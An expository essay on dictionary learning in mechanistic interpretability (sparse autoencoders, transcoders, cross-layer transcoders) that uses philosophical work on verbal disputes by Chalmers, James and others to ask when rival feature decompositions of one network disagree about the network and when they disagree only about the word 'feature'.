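# Verbal and substantive disagreement between feature decompositions of one neural network

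## Dictionaries fitted to a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Much of its recent work relies on dictionary learning. A researcher records a trained network's activations, which are the numbers it holds partway through a computation, and fits a long list of basic items, often called "features", so that each recorded state is approximately a sum of a few of them. Several tools produce such lists, and two lists for the same network may differ. Some of the resulting disagreements may be about the network, while others may be what philosophers call merely verbal, arising only because two people use a word differently.

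### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in words and puts out words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers in between. More exactly, an activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one word while it processes an input. (Here "word" means a token, which is a word or piece of a word.) In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, the vector that passes from each layer to the next is 4,096 numbers long.

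Most of today's language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer layer works. An attention part moves information between words. A feed-forward part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each word separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the vector to a longer one, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry (for example, by replacing negative numbers with zero), and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons.

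Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning, and some of them do have a recognizable one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on the Pythia language models in which single neurons in the middle layers respond to French text or to program code. In the same experiments, some neurons in the early layers respond to one compound word and also to unrelated strings of words. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and there are a great many of them.

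One possible reason a neuron responds to more than one property of the text is the choice of axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two properties along two perpendicular directions. If the directions lie along the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to one property. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, although no information is lost and the directions are still perpendicular.

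The more consequential explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer stores more directions than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so any more must overlap with some of the others. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two, which measures how far one points along the other, is −1/2. Each direction stands for one property of a text. A text that has only the first property, at strength *t*, produces an activation of *t* times the first direction. Its inner products with the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers the true strengths exactly, so in this case two dimensions store three properties without loss.

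Errors arise when properties occur together. With two of them present at strength *t*, the same procedure returns only *t*/2 for each. With all three present at equal strength, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no procedure can distinguish this text from one that has none of the properties. Superposition is therefore useful when each property is rare, as being in French and mentioning a dog are.

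Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it and dictionary learning can return readable items where there is no superposition. The hypothesis does explain why the dictionaries are so long. If 4,096 numbers hold more than 4,096 directions, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension.

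### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a dictionary trained to reproduce an activation from itself while using few entries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, write it as two functions. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of strengths:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

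The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here **x** has *n* numbers and *f*(**x**) has *M*, where *M* is much larger than *n*. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row for each entry of the dictionary. Multiplying it by **x** gives *M* scores, the inner products of the activation with each row, and $b_{enc}$ shifts each score by a fixed amount. The function σ then sets the low scores to zero. In the version McDougall and colleagues mostly use, each entry has its own learned threshold, and scores above the threshold pass through unchanged. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space. The output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength in *f*(**x**), plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$.

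Each dictionary entry consists of a rule for when it activates (its row and threshold in the encoder) and a direction (its column in the decoder). McDougall and colleagues call an entry a "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from whatever units the network itself may use. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer "feature" for the entries of their own dictionaries because they think the word better conveys the entries' role in a computation.

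Training adjusts the matrices, shifts and thresholds to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on average over many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents that are on, meaning their strength is above zero, and λ is the penalty the researcher sets for each one. A higher λ makes the descriptions shorter but the copies less accurate.

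The number of active latents is hard to train on directly, because a tiny change in a strength usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the strength. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead. Training could then lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder column to compensate, without reducing the number of active latents. The usual remedy is to fix the length of each column at one. TopK SAEs instead drop the penalty and keep only the *k* highest scores for each activation, so the researcher sets the number of active latents directly.

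An SAE's character depends mostly on two settings, both chosen by the researcher: how many latents it has and how many are on at once. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) supplies SAEs for Qwen3-8B with about 65,000 latents per layer, sixteen for every number in the activation, of which 50 or 100 are on at each word. The Gemma 3 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of between 10 and 150 on at a time. Shi and colleagues state that the size of a dictionary is a setting, not a count of what the network contains, so a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence that Gemma contains a million of anything.

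Neither term of the loss depends on whether a latent means anything to a person, and researchers label latents only after training. A researcher collects the passages of text that activate a latent strongly and looks for what they have in common, or has another language model do so. The researcher then needs to test the label, commonly by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, or subtracting it, and observing the output. The Qwen Team describe a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. One latent that was strongly active during the faulty answer was labelled as Chinese-language text, and when they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English.

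Such interventions, called steering, are the most common application of SAEs. The Qwen Team also use latents to spot redundant questions in benchmarks, classify toxic text in several languages and discourage unwanted language-switching during training. In early 2026, Anthropic tried SAEs in the pre-release alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. But when Google DeepMind's interpretability team presented its new dictionaries in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it noted that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

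### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a network at one place. It leaves open how the network gets from one state to the next, and the MLP makes that hard to work out. An SAE direction typically involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the influence of a latent before the MLP on a latent after it changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a way round this. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output. With **x** now standing for the MLP's input, and TC(**x**) for the transcoder's output, they minimise

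$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where *z*(**x**) is the list of latent strengths and the last term is λ times their sum. The training objective is the only difference from an SAE. It does change what a latent is, though, since the switching-on rule now applies to what enters the MLP and the direction belongs to what comes out.

In exchange, the connections between latents become simple. The direct contribution of a transcoder latent in an early layer to the score of one in a later layer is the earlier latent's strength multiplied by the inner product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder row. The strength varies with the input, but the inner product is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can calculate it without running any text through the model. A similar calculation shows which words directly raise a latent's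 score. For one latent in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the word-pieces with the highest values included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. These fixed connections describe the transcoder, and they apply to the network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

The main use of transcoders is to trace circuits, the chains of intermediate steps by which a network arrives at an output. A chain of single-layer transcoders tends to be longer than it need be, because a direction that persists in the residual stream can show up again as a new latent in layer after layer. The cross-layer transcoder removes much of this repetition. Its latents each take their input from one layer, but they may contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen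 and colleagues write the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read from layer ℓ′, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers, together with a sparsity penalty over all the latents. This is expensive. A 36-layer model needs 36 encoders and 666 decoders.

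Ameisen and colleagues substitute the trained dictionary for the network's MLPs and call the result a replacement model. On its own, their largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer, so that the outputs match exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents raised or lowered which others as the model produced its answer. The two models may still reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the steps match, and they estimate it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the responses.

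Researchers have used these graphs to study how language models plan ahead and handle several languages, and how jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) succeed. Barez and colleagues count few applications so far and blame the method's cost and complexity, but work on it continues. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 32,768 latents per layer. It has nearly 1.2 million latents in all, of which 360 are on at each word. It fits better than the rival designs in their comparison, but leaves 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over the layers. With that much unexplained, a different list of latents could fit about as well.

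### Four kinds of clash

Two dictionaries of one model clash when some latent in one has no counterpart in the other that activates on the same inputs and has the same effect. There are many opportunities for this. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs of the residual stream in four sizes, each at three levels of sparsity. That makes twelve dictionaries for a single place in the network, not counting the transcoders or the repeat runs.

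Clashes come from four sources.

- **Size.** One researcher fits 16,000 latents to a layer and another fits a million.
- **Random starting point.** Two researchers use the same data and the same settings, but their training runs begin from different random numbers.
- **Training target.** One researcher trains an SAE to copy the activation that enters an MLP, while another trains a transcoder to predict what comes out.
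- **Shape of unit.** One researcher admits only single directions, each with a strength, while another also admits curved units, such as a circle on which every day of the week has its place.

In each case, both researchers may have done competent work, and each can point to low reconstruction error, few latents in use and sensible labels. Suppose each says of their own list, "These are the model's features." Are they disagreeing about the model?

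## What makes a dispute merely verbal, and two tests for it

The standard example of a merely verbal dispute comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture that the philosopher William James published in 1907. James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing about an imagined squirrel clinging to one side of a tree trunk while a man stood on the other. The man runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but the party was evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel. Each side wanted James's support.

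James answered that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If they meant being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he does not, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him. Everyone in the party agreed on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so the distinction left them nothing to argue about. Most of them accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round".

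Two researchers who each say of their own dictionary "These are the model's features" may be disagreeing only about words, as the campers were, or they may be disagreeing about the network. To tell which, we need a definition of a verbal dispute and a way to detect one.

### A disagreement about meaning

Philosophers call what someone says with a sentence a proposition. An obvious definition is that a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the sentence expresses one proposition, *p*, for the person who asserts it and another, *q*, for the person who denies it, and both people agree that *p* is true and *q* is false.

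The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), considers this definition too narrow. Suppose the campers use "go round" with deference, meaning whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and suppose that is just one thing. Then one side asserts the same proposition that the other denies, and one of them is right, so the dispute is not verbal by this definition. Yet the campers still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and they argue only because some of them are mistaken about English.

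*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) quotes an example of a verbal dispute from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, remarks that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a German speaker, replies that there are far fewer than that, because he thinks the English "billion" means a million million, as the German "Billion" does. Both are speaking English, so Guido denies exactly what Fozzy asserts, and he is wrong. But they may still agree completely about the size of the world's population.

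Chalmers therefore calls a dispute over a sentence broadly verbal when the parties disagree about what some term in it means and this disagreement wholly explains the dispute. Disagreeing about what a term applies to is not enough. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer disagree about whether "murderer" applies to him, but they can mean the same thing by the word. The explanation also has to be of the right kind. If two people quarrel over a word, come to dislike each other and then contradict each other about everything out of spite, their later disputes are not verbal.

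Someone might object that a dispute in which one side is right should not count as verbal. Chalmers sees no point in a verbal dispute about "verbal dispute", and observes that the deferential campers are wasting their time just as the original ones were. *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a thesis from the University of St Andrews, goes further and argues that talking past each other and not really disagreeing deserve the name equally.

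Eli Hirsch, a philosopher who regards many disputes about what exists as verbal, deals with deference differently. As Chalmers reports it, Hirsch imagines each disputant living in a community where everybody uses words as that disputant does. The dispute is verbal if, on a correct interpretation of the two languages, both disputants would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. This test handles the deferential campers well. To apply it to the two researchers, we can imagine one laboratory where everybody uses "feature" as the first researcher does and another where everybody uses it as the second does, and ask whether each laboratory could accept all of the other's papers after translation.

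Chalmers objects that people can be wrong about the meaning of a word without deferring to anyone. For example, two people might agree that Sue said something false that she believed was true. One says she lied, because they have never thought hard about the word and assume that any false statement is a lie. The other denies it. On reflection, the first speaker would withdraw the claim. Surrounding this speaker with people who talk the same way wouldn't change what their word "lie" means, since it already has its usual meaning and they have misjudged it. Hirsch's criterion therefore classes the dispute as non-verbal, even though the two agree about everything Sue did.

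Chalmers's own definition also has a weakness. It assumes that people who use a word have beliefs, if only tacit ones, about its meaning. Cohnitz replies that young children use words competently before they can make judgements about words. Guido's case is also a problem. If the wider community fixes the content of his thoughts as well as of his sentences, then he believes that "billion" means billion, and it is hard to say what he and Fozzy disagree about. Chalmers has a fallback definition that doesn't require such beliefs. It counts a dispute as verbal if the parties, being reasonable, would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the meaning of the term. Chalmers's lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, contrast a dispute about whether Pluto is a planet, which would end once the parties agreed on the meaning of "planet", with one about whether Oswald killed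 Kennedy, which could continue even if they agreed on the meaning of "killed". Cohnitz thinks the fallback definition is closer to the truth. The problem with the original definition is less pressing for researchers who argue about their terms in print, as those who prefer "latent" and those who prefer "feature" do.

### Wholly, partly and merely verbal

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree on. James's friends had a verbal dispute over the sentence "The man goes round the squirrel." Two other people might agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, and their dispute over the same sentence would be about the animal. Similarly, "This model has a feature for French" could be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of researchers and a factual dispute between another.

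A dispute can also be what Chalmers calls partly verbal. If one of the campers had thought that the squirrel got tired halfway round, the party would have been arguing partly about the meaning of "round" and partly about the squirrel. Chalmers calls a dispute wholly verbal only when disagreement about meaning fully explains it. Agreement can also be verbal, when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

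A wholly verbal dispute can still matter. A court may know every fact about a killing and still have to decide whether it counts as murder, and a person's freedom depends on the decision. The same goes for "torture" in politics and for almost any word in a contract. A dispute is *merely* verbal when it is wholly verbal and nothing of interest depends on how the word is used. The campers' dispute was merely verbal because they wanted to know about the man and the squirrel, and no fact about either depended on how they used "round".

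A dispute can be pointless without being verbal. Two people who argued about whether the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of π contain an odd or an even number of odd digits would gain little from settling it, but they would be disagreeing about π rather than about words.

Calling a dispute merely verbal is therefore a definite and unflattering claim about the two people involved. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, points out that this claim carries a heavy burden of proof when those people are known for choosing their words carefully. Whoever makes the claim has to show that an ambiguity explains the whole dispute, not just that a word is ambiguous.

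### The elimination test

James could settle the argument about the squirrel because both meanings of "go round" were easy to state. But people often use a word well without being able to define it. In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, yet he accepts the differences Linnaeus lists between whales and other fish, such as lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus seem to disagree only about the word "fish", and they could do so even if neither could define it.

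Chalmers's method of elimination avoids the need for definitions. To apply it to a dispute over a sentence S that contains a suspect term T:

1. Bar T, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms of it.
2. Look for a new sentence, S′, that the parties can state in the remaining vocabulary, over which they disagree non-verbally, and whose dispute is part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least a substantive dispute lies close by. If there is none, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the parties have simply run out of words.

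If two people disagree about whether Simpson is a murderer and are barred from using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. That is plainly a factual question, and it is part of their original dispute. By contrast, if two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and are barred from using the word "planet", they can find that they agree about Pluto's mass, shape and orbit.

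The second step depends on what makes one dispute part of another. Chalmers's working answer is that a dispute over S′ is part of a dispute over S when reasonable parties would agree that S is true if they came to agree that S′ is true, and that S is false if they came to agree that S′ is false.

Taken alone, this is too broad. Some people who argue about Pluto also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition when choosing terms. Settling that question might well settle what to say about Pluto, but only by settling what to call a planet. Chalmers therefore excludes any remaining disagreement that bears on the original one only through a disagreement about how to use the term.

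If the parties find a sentence they disagree about but cannot tell whether this new disagreement is verbal, they repeat the procedure on whichever word now looks suspect. In most cases, they end up either agreeing or disagreeing about a fact. Chalmers allows exceptions for a few words, possibly including "ought" and "conscious", that are so basic that nothing more basic could replace them. He calls disputes over these words bedrock disputes.

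The method cannot define a verbal dispute, because its second step already requires a disagreement that is not verbal. Chalmers offers it as a heuristic for using clear cases to decide unclear ones. It is more reliable when the parties find no non-verbal disagreement than when they find one, because learning a new fact can occasionally change two people's minds in a way that hides a difference in how they use a word.

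The subscript gambit is a special version of this test for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They then stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If they now disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, that is what they were arguing about. If they agree on everything they can think of about the two abilities, such as that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be worth more if anyone had it, they disagreed only about the word "freedom".

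The gambit also applies to dictionaries. Suppose one researcher says that a model's features are the latents of a dictionary with 16,000 entries, and another says that they are the latents of a dictionary with a million. Call the first set features₁ and the second features₂. The researchers can look up each dictionary's reconstruction error and the number of latents active at each word, and will presumably agree about both. But they may still disagree about whether the model arrives at its answers by way of features₂ and not features₁. That would be a disagreement about the network, although "by way of" might need a round of elimination too.

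Chalmers concludes from such examples that we should list the jobs we want X to do and find out what can do each of them, instead of asking what X is. Different things may be good candidates for different jobs, as he thinks is the case with "gene", and it then matters little which of them we call X.

### The prediction test

An older test is based on practical consequences. In his 1878 article "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed that our idea of an object consists in our idea of its practical effects, meaning what sensations to expect from it and what reactions to prepare. William James took up the principle twenty years later and made it a method for ending disputes. We ask what practical difference it would make if one side were right rather than the other. If we can find none, the dispute is idle.

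James's best illustration comes from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued about substances they called tautomerous. Some thought that an unstable hydrogen atom oscillated inside them, and others that they were unstable mixtures of two substances. Ostwald thought the argument would never have begun if the chemists had asked which experiment would come out differently depending on who was right, because they would have seen that none would. He compared it to arguing about whether a brownie or an elf made dough rise.

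To apply this test to a dispute about a network, we ask each side which measurement or intervention would have a different result if that side were right and its opponent wrong. Such questions are unusually easy to answer for a network. A researcher can suppress a latent and run the same model on the same prompt again, as the Qwen Team did with their Chinese-language latent, whereas historians and astronomers cannot rerun the events they study.

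Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, combined the two tests in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The title refers to a party game in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of several related words. In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it does not. When neither may use "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experiences, so they have nothing to argue about. They do disagree if Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to survive, but they could easily miss this if both called Socrates "human" with different conditions for being human in mind.

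A shared word can hide a disagreement as well as create the appearance of one. In the second half of the example, Yudkowsky imagines futurists who all say that there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using the term, they might describe quite different things. The test is therefore worth applying to agreements too. Two researchers who both say that a model has a feature for French may expect different things to happen when they suppress it.

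Yudkowsky is also stricter than Chalmers about what may replace the barred word. He warns against inventing a new word and recommends describing observable results and inner mechanisms. The labels in the subscript gambit cause trouble only if people forget that each is short for an explicit description and start to argue about what freedom₁ really is.

### Where the two tests part company

Two people can differ in content while predicting all the same observations, as in the argument about the digits of π. No computer will ever work through 10<sup>100</sup> digits, so neither person expects to see anything that the other does not. Yet there is no word whose removal would end the disagreement. By James's standard the dispute is idle. He goes further and holds that alternatives without a practical difference mean practically the same thing. This is a strong theory of meaning, and it would imply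 that "odd" and "even" mean practically the same thing in the claims about π.

One can use the prediction test without accepting the theory. If the parties then fail to find a prediction on which they differ, this shows only that they cannot at present settle the matter with the experiments they have thought of. Ostwald's verdict on the chemists depended on there being no relevant experiment that everyone had overlooked. This matters for dictionaries because of the problem of mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers may disagree about which steps the network itself takes to reach an output and be unable to name an experiment that would decide between them. Their dispute would not be verbal, even though the evidence would underdetermine the answer.

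In the opposite case, two people make different predictions but disagree only about language. Fozzy and Guido expect different numbers under "billion" in an English dictionary. Albert and Barry may disagree about whether most people would say the tree made a sound. A survey could test these predictions, but they are about speakers, not populations or trees. The prediction test therefore needs the restriction that Chalmers places on elimination, so predictions about how people use the contested word do not count. If one researcher expects the next paper on Gemma to report a million features and another expects 16,000, they have so far disagreed only about what the paper will report, not about Gemma.

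When something practical depends on the answer, Chalmers separates verbal from substantive disputes by asking whether facts about usage could settle them. Suppose someone offers a prize that pays out only if the man went round the squirrel. Given what the campers already agree on, they can still settle the matter by finding out how people use "go round". The exact position of a particle normally matters to nobody, but the path of an asteroid heading for Earth could depend on it. Studying usage would not help settle a dispute about that position.

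### Objections

James's dissatisfied campers, the ones who meant plain English "round", had a complaint that comes up whenever someone applies these tests: we agree about everything you can say about X₁ and X₂, but we still disagree about which of them is really X. Yudkowsky describes the feeling well in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*. We know where Pluto is, where it is going, its shape and its mass, but whether it is a planet still seems to be an open question.

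Chalmers asks what the leftover question could be about. If it is about how some community uses the word, it is a question for linguists. If it is about which of the two is closer to our ordinary concept, it is a question for psychologists. If it is about which of them plays some important role, the parties can state the question without the word, so it is not left over. (The philosopher Theodore Sider, in a debate with Hirsch, argues that one candidate meaning may fit the structure of the world better than its rivals.) Chalmers thinks that once people have settled these matters, still wanting to know which is really X would be a kind of fetishism.

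Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, develops the complaint further than James's campers did. A fisherman and a biologist agree that whales are warm-blooded aquatic vertebrates with lungs, but disagree about whether whales are fish. The usual diagnosis is that they disagree about what "fish" means, but Sassarini replies that they may instead disagree about what it is to be a fish. Two people could disagree about that without knowing the English word, and a dictionary would not help them resolve it. They would have to consider, for example, whether common ancestry matters more for biological classification than the ability to interbreed.

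The fisherman and the biologist can discuss ancestry and interbreeding without using the word "fish". If they disagree about which is more important to biology, their disagreement survives the elimination of the word, and Chalmers and Sassarini can both call it substantive. The two philosophers differ only about the case where the fisherman and the biologist also agree about classification but keep arguing. Sassarini maintains that even this need not be a verbal dispute. She argues that whether the two already agree on everything depends on a general puzzle about belief, which is whether someone who believes that Hesperus is visible thereby believes that Phosphorus is, given that both names refer to Venus. Chalmers can grant that one of the disputants is missing a fact, but at worst it is a fact they already know under another description. Whatever the right view of belief, further study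 of whales would not help, nor would further study of a network in the corresponding case.

Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, criticizes the elimination test itself, beginning with the two halves of Chalmers's account of when one dispute is part of another. Hanna says that John has no car. Muriel, who has mixed up "car" and "cat", says that he does have one, meaning a cat, but she also believes that he has just bought a BMW. Hanna explains that John no longer has his Toyota. Muriel can accept this and still reasonably deny that he has no car, because she believes he has the BMW. So the dispute about the Toyota can be part of the larger dispute even though agreeing on it would not bring agreement on the whole. Vermeulen proposes dropping the first half of the account, which seems to lose little.

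Deference causes more trouble for the test. Muriel, now a German speaker, says that John has bought a "beamer", which in German is a video projector. Hanna, an American, takes her to mean a BMW and denies it. If Hanna also thinks that John has not bought a projector, they really do disagree about whether he bought one. But even if they came to agree that he had, they should not agree that he had bought a "beamer", because in English that would mean a BMW. The test therefore goes wrong in the kind of case that led Chalmers to his definition. Vermeulen suggests looking at what Muriel meant by the sentence rather than what it means in English, though she is unsure how the details would work. In practice, it is simpler for the disputants to recognize that they disagree about the projector and drop the original sentence.

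Vermeulen's main criticism is that elimination does too little. One philosopher defines terrorism as violence against non-combatants for political purposes. Another defines it as political violence intended to spread fear in a wider community. They argue about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. Barring the word ends their argument, but it does not help the next two philosophers who take up the subject or settle which category is more important for ethics. Vermeulen calls such disputes vital and proposes to resolve them by explication, the deliberate refinement of a term to suit stated aims, which she adapts from Rudolf Carnap. Chalmers agrees that what a word ought to mean can be a serious question, and thinks the argument about Pluto is best understood as a dispute over that question. Vermeulen's criticism therefore concerns what to do after the diagnosis and does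 not challenge the diagnosis itself.

A more worrying possibility is that the parties misunderstand each other's replacement words. They would then seem to agree after elimination, and one would dismiss a real dispute as verbal. Chalmers proposes repeating the procedure in the hope of eventually reaching words that nobody contests. Cohnitz doubts that this must succeed. Borrowing an example from Chalmers, he imagines two apples on a table. Humans count two objects, but Martians count three because they treat any combination of objects as a further object. The two sides can introduce the terms "h-object" and "m-object" and agree that there are two h-objects and three m-objects. They may still disagree about what really exists, because each side has its own basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, in which the two sides are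 talking past each other and no new vocabulary will let them discover that they are.

That problem arises for concepts as basic as existence. For ordinary terms, the procedure usually takes only a step or two to reach words both sides understand the same way. If Albert and Barry disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", Yudkowsky would have them say "pressure waves in a material medium" and, if necessary, write down the wave equation. It takes even fewer steps for neural networks, because much of the vocabulary stands for arithmetic. Anyone unsure what a colleague means by a latent being "on" can check the encoder's formula, and if the two mean different things, they will eventually get different numbers.

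Words such as "represents" and "uses" are less clear. Two researchers may both accept the sentence "the network uses this direction" without yet agreeing on anything about the network. One may mean only that it is possible to tell from the direction whether the text is in French, while the other means that removing the direction would change the network's output.

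## What people mean by "feature"

The claim that a model has "a feature for French" can be read in the same two ways as the claim that the network "uses" a direction, and the word "feature" is itself ambiguous. In *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes three meanings. A feature may be an input property, such as a text's being in English. It may be an internal pattern, which is the pattern of activity by which a network represents that property. Or it may be a latent, which is one entry in a dictionary that a researcher has trained.

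A writer can easily use all three senses in one sentence without noticing. In Smith's example, a network represents features of the input with linear features, which feature 3242 of an SAE recovers well. In plainer terms, the network represents properties of the text by directions in its activations, and latent 3242 matches one of those directions. This wording makes it obvious that the match is a separate claim, which someone has to check.

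Smith considers the usual practice of calling SAE latents "features" sloppy at best, and thinks that at worst it begs the question of whether latents are interpretable or useful. He and his team therefore use "feature" only for properties and patterns, and call the entries of an SAE latents. His example is the representation of numbers. We can ask whether a network has a localized representation of numbers and, if so, where it is, how many dimensions it takes up and what shape it has. Whether a latent in a particular SAE captures that representation is a separate question, and the answer could be no even if the network represents numbers very clearly.

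This proposal still uses one word for both properties and patterns. Philosophers of cognitive science have separate terms for them, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends to interpretability researchers. The vehicle of a representation is the internal signal or activity whose function is to carry information about something, and the content is what the vehicle represents. When a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge, the vehicle is some arrangement of numbers in the model and the content is the bridge.

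Content and vehicles raise different research questions. Questions about content include whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only which words tend to occur together, and whether it represents anything about its user. Questions about vehicles include whether the model encodes a given property in one neuron or in a direction across many neurons, and how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

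*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses "feature" in two senses within a few lines. It defines features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode, then gives its aims as identifying features and using them to steer what the model generates. Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, usually that of a latent, so the features used for steering are directions rather than properties of an antibody.

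### What a feature has to do

Other definitions specify what a thing has to do to count as a feature. The most demanding definition is that features are computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. Researchers often give this definition when asked for one, and compare their work to decompiling software, which means recovering readable source code from machine code. The comparison assumes that there is one clean algorithm to recover and that we could recognize it.

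Both assumptions can cause problems even in a tiny network. Researchers have explained an MLP in a network trained on modular addition, which wraps round like hours on a clock, in three successive ways. They first checked every possible input and concluded that the MLP was in effect multiplying sines and cosines. Researchers later hypothesized that it computed *xy* as the difference between (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4, approximating each term with straight-line segments. Further work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral that gives the right value. The known examples of primitives that researchers are sure about come from toy models like this one, not from language models.

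In practice, people usually use "feature" more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents, where manipulating the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. In a careful version of this usage, Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept's presence or expression. The structure may be a direction or something more complicated, and it need not be unique. A direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests qualifies even if the model also represents refusal in other ways elsewhere.

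Even Barez and colleagues do not always keep to this definition. They warn earlier that many of the features SAEs extract may be "non-causal or illusory", but their definition rules out non-causal features, so they must mean latents there.

Theoretical work often assumes that features exist without defining what they are. In toy models of superposition, for instance, the researcher makes up a list of features and feeds them to the network. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assumes that hidden factors generate the observed data and studies when an observer can recover those factors.

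Chris Olah's team at Anthropic has suggested another definition, on which a feature is something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. A 2024 forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, welcomed the lack of reference to human concepts but complained that the definition only raised the question of what such a network would dedicate a neuron to. The definition also makes what counts as a feature depend on a larger network that nobody has trained.

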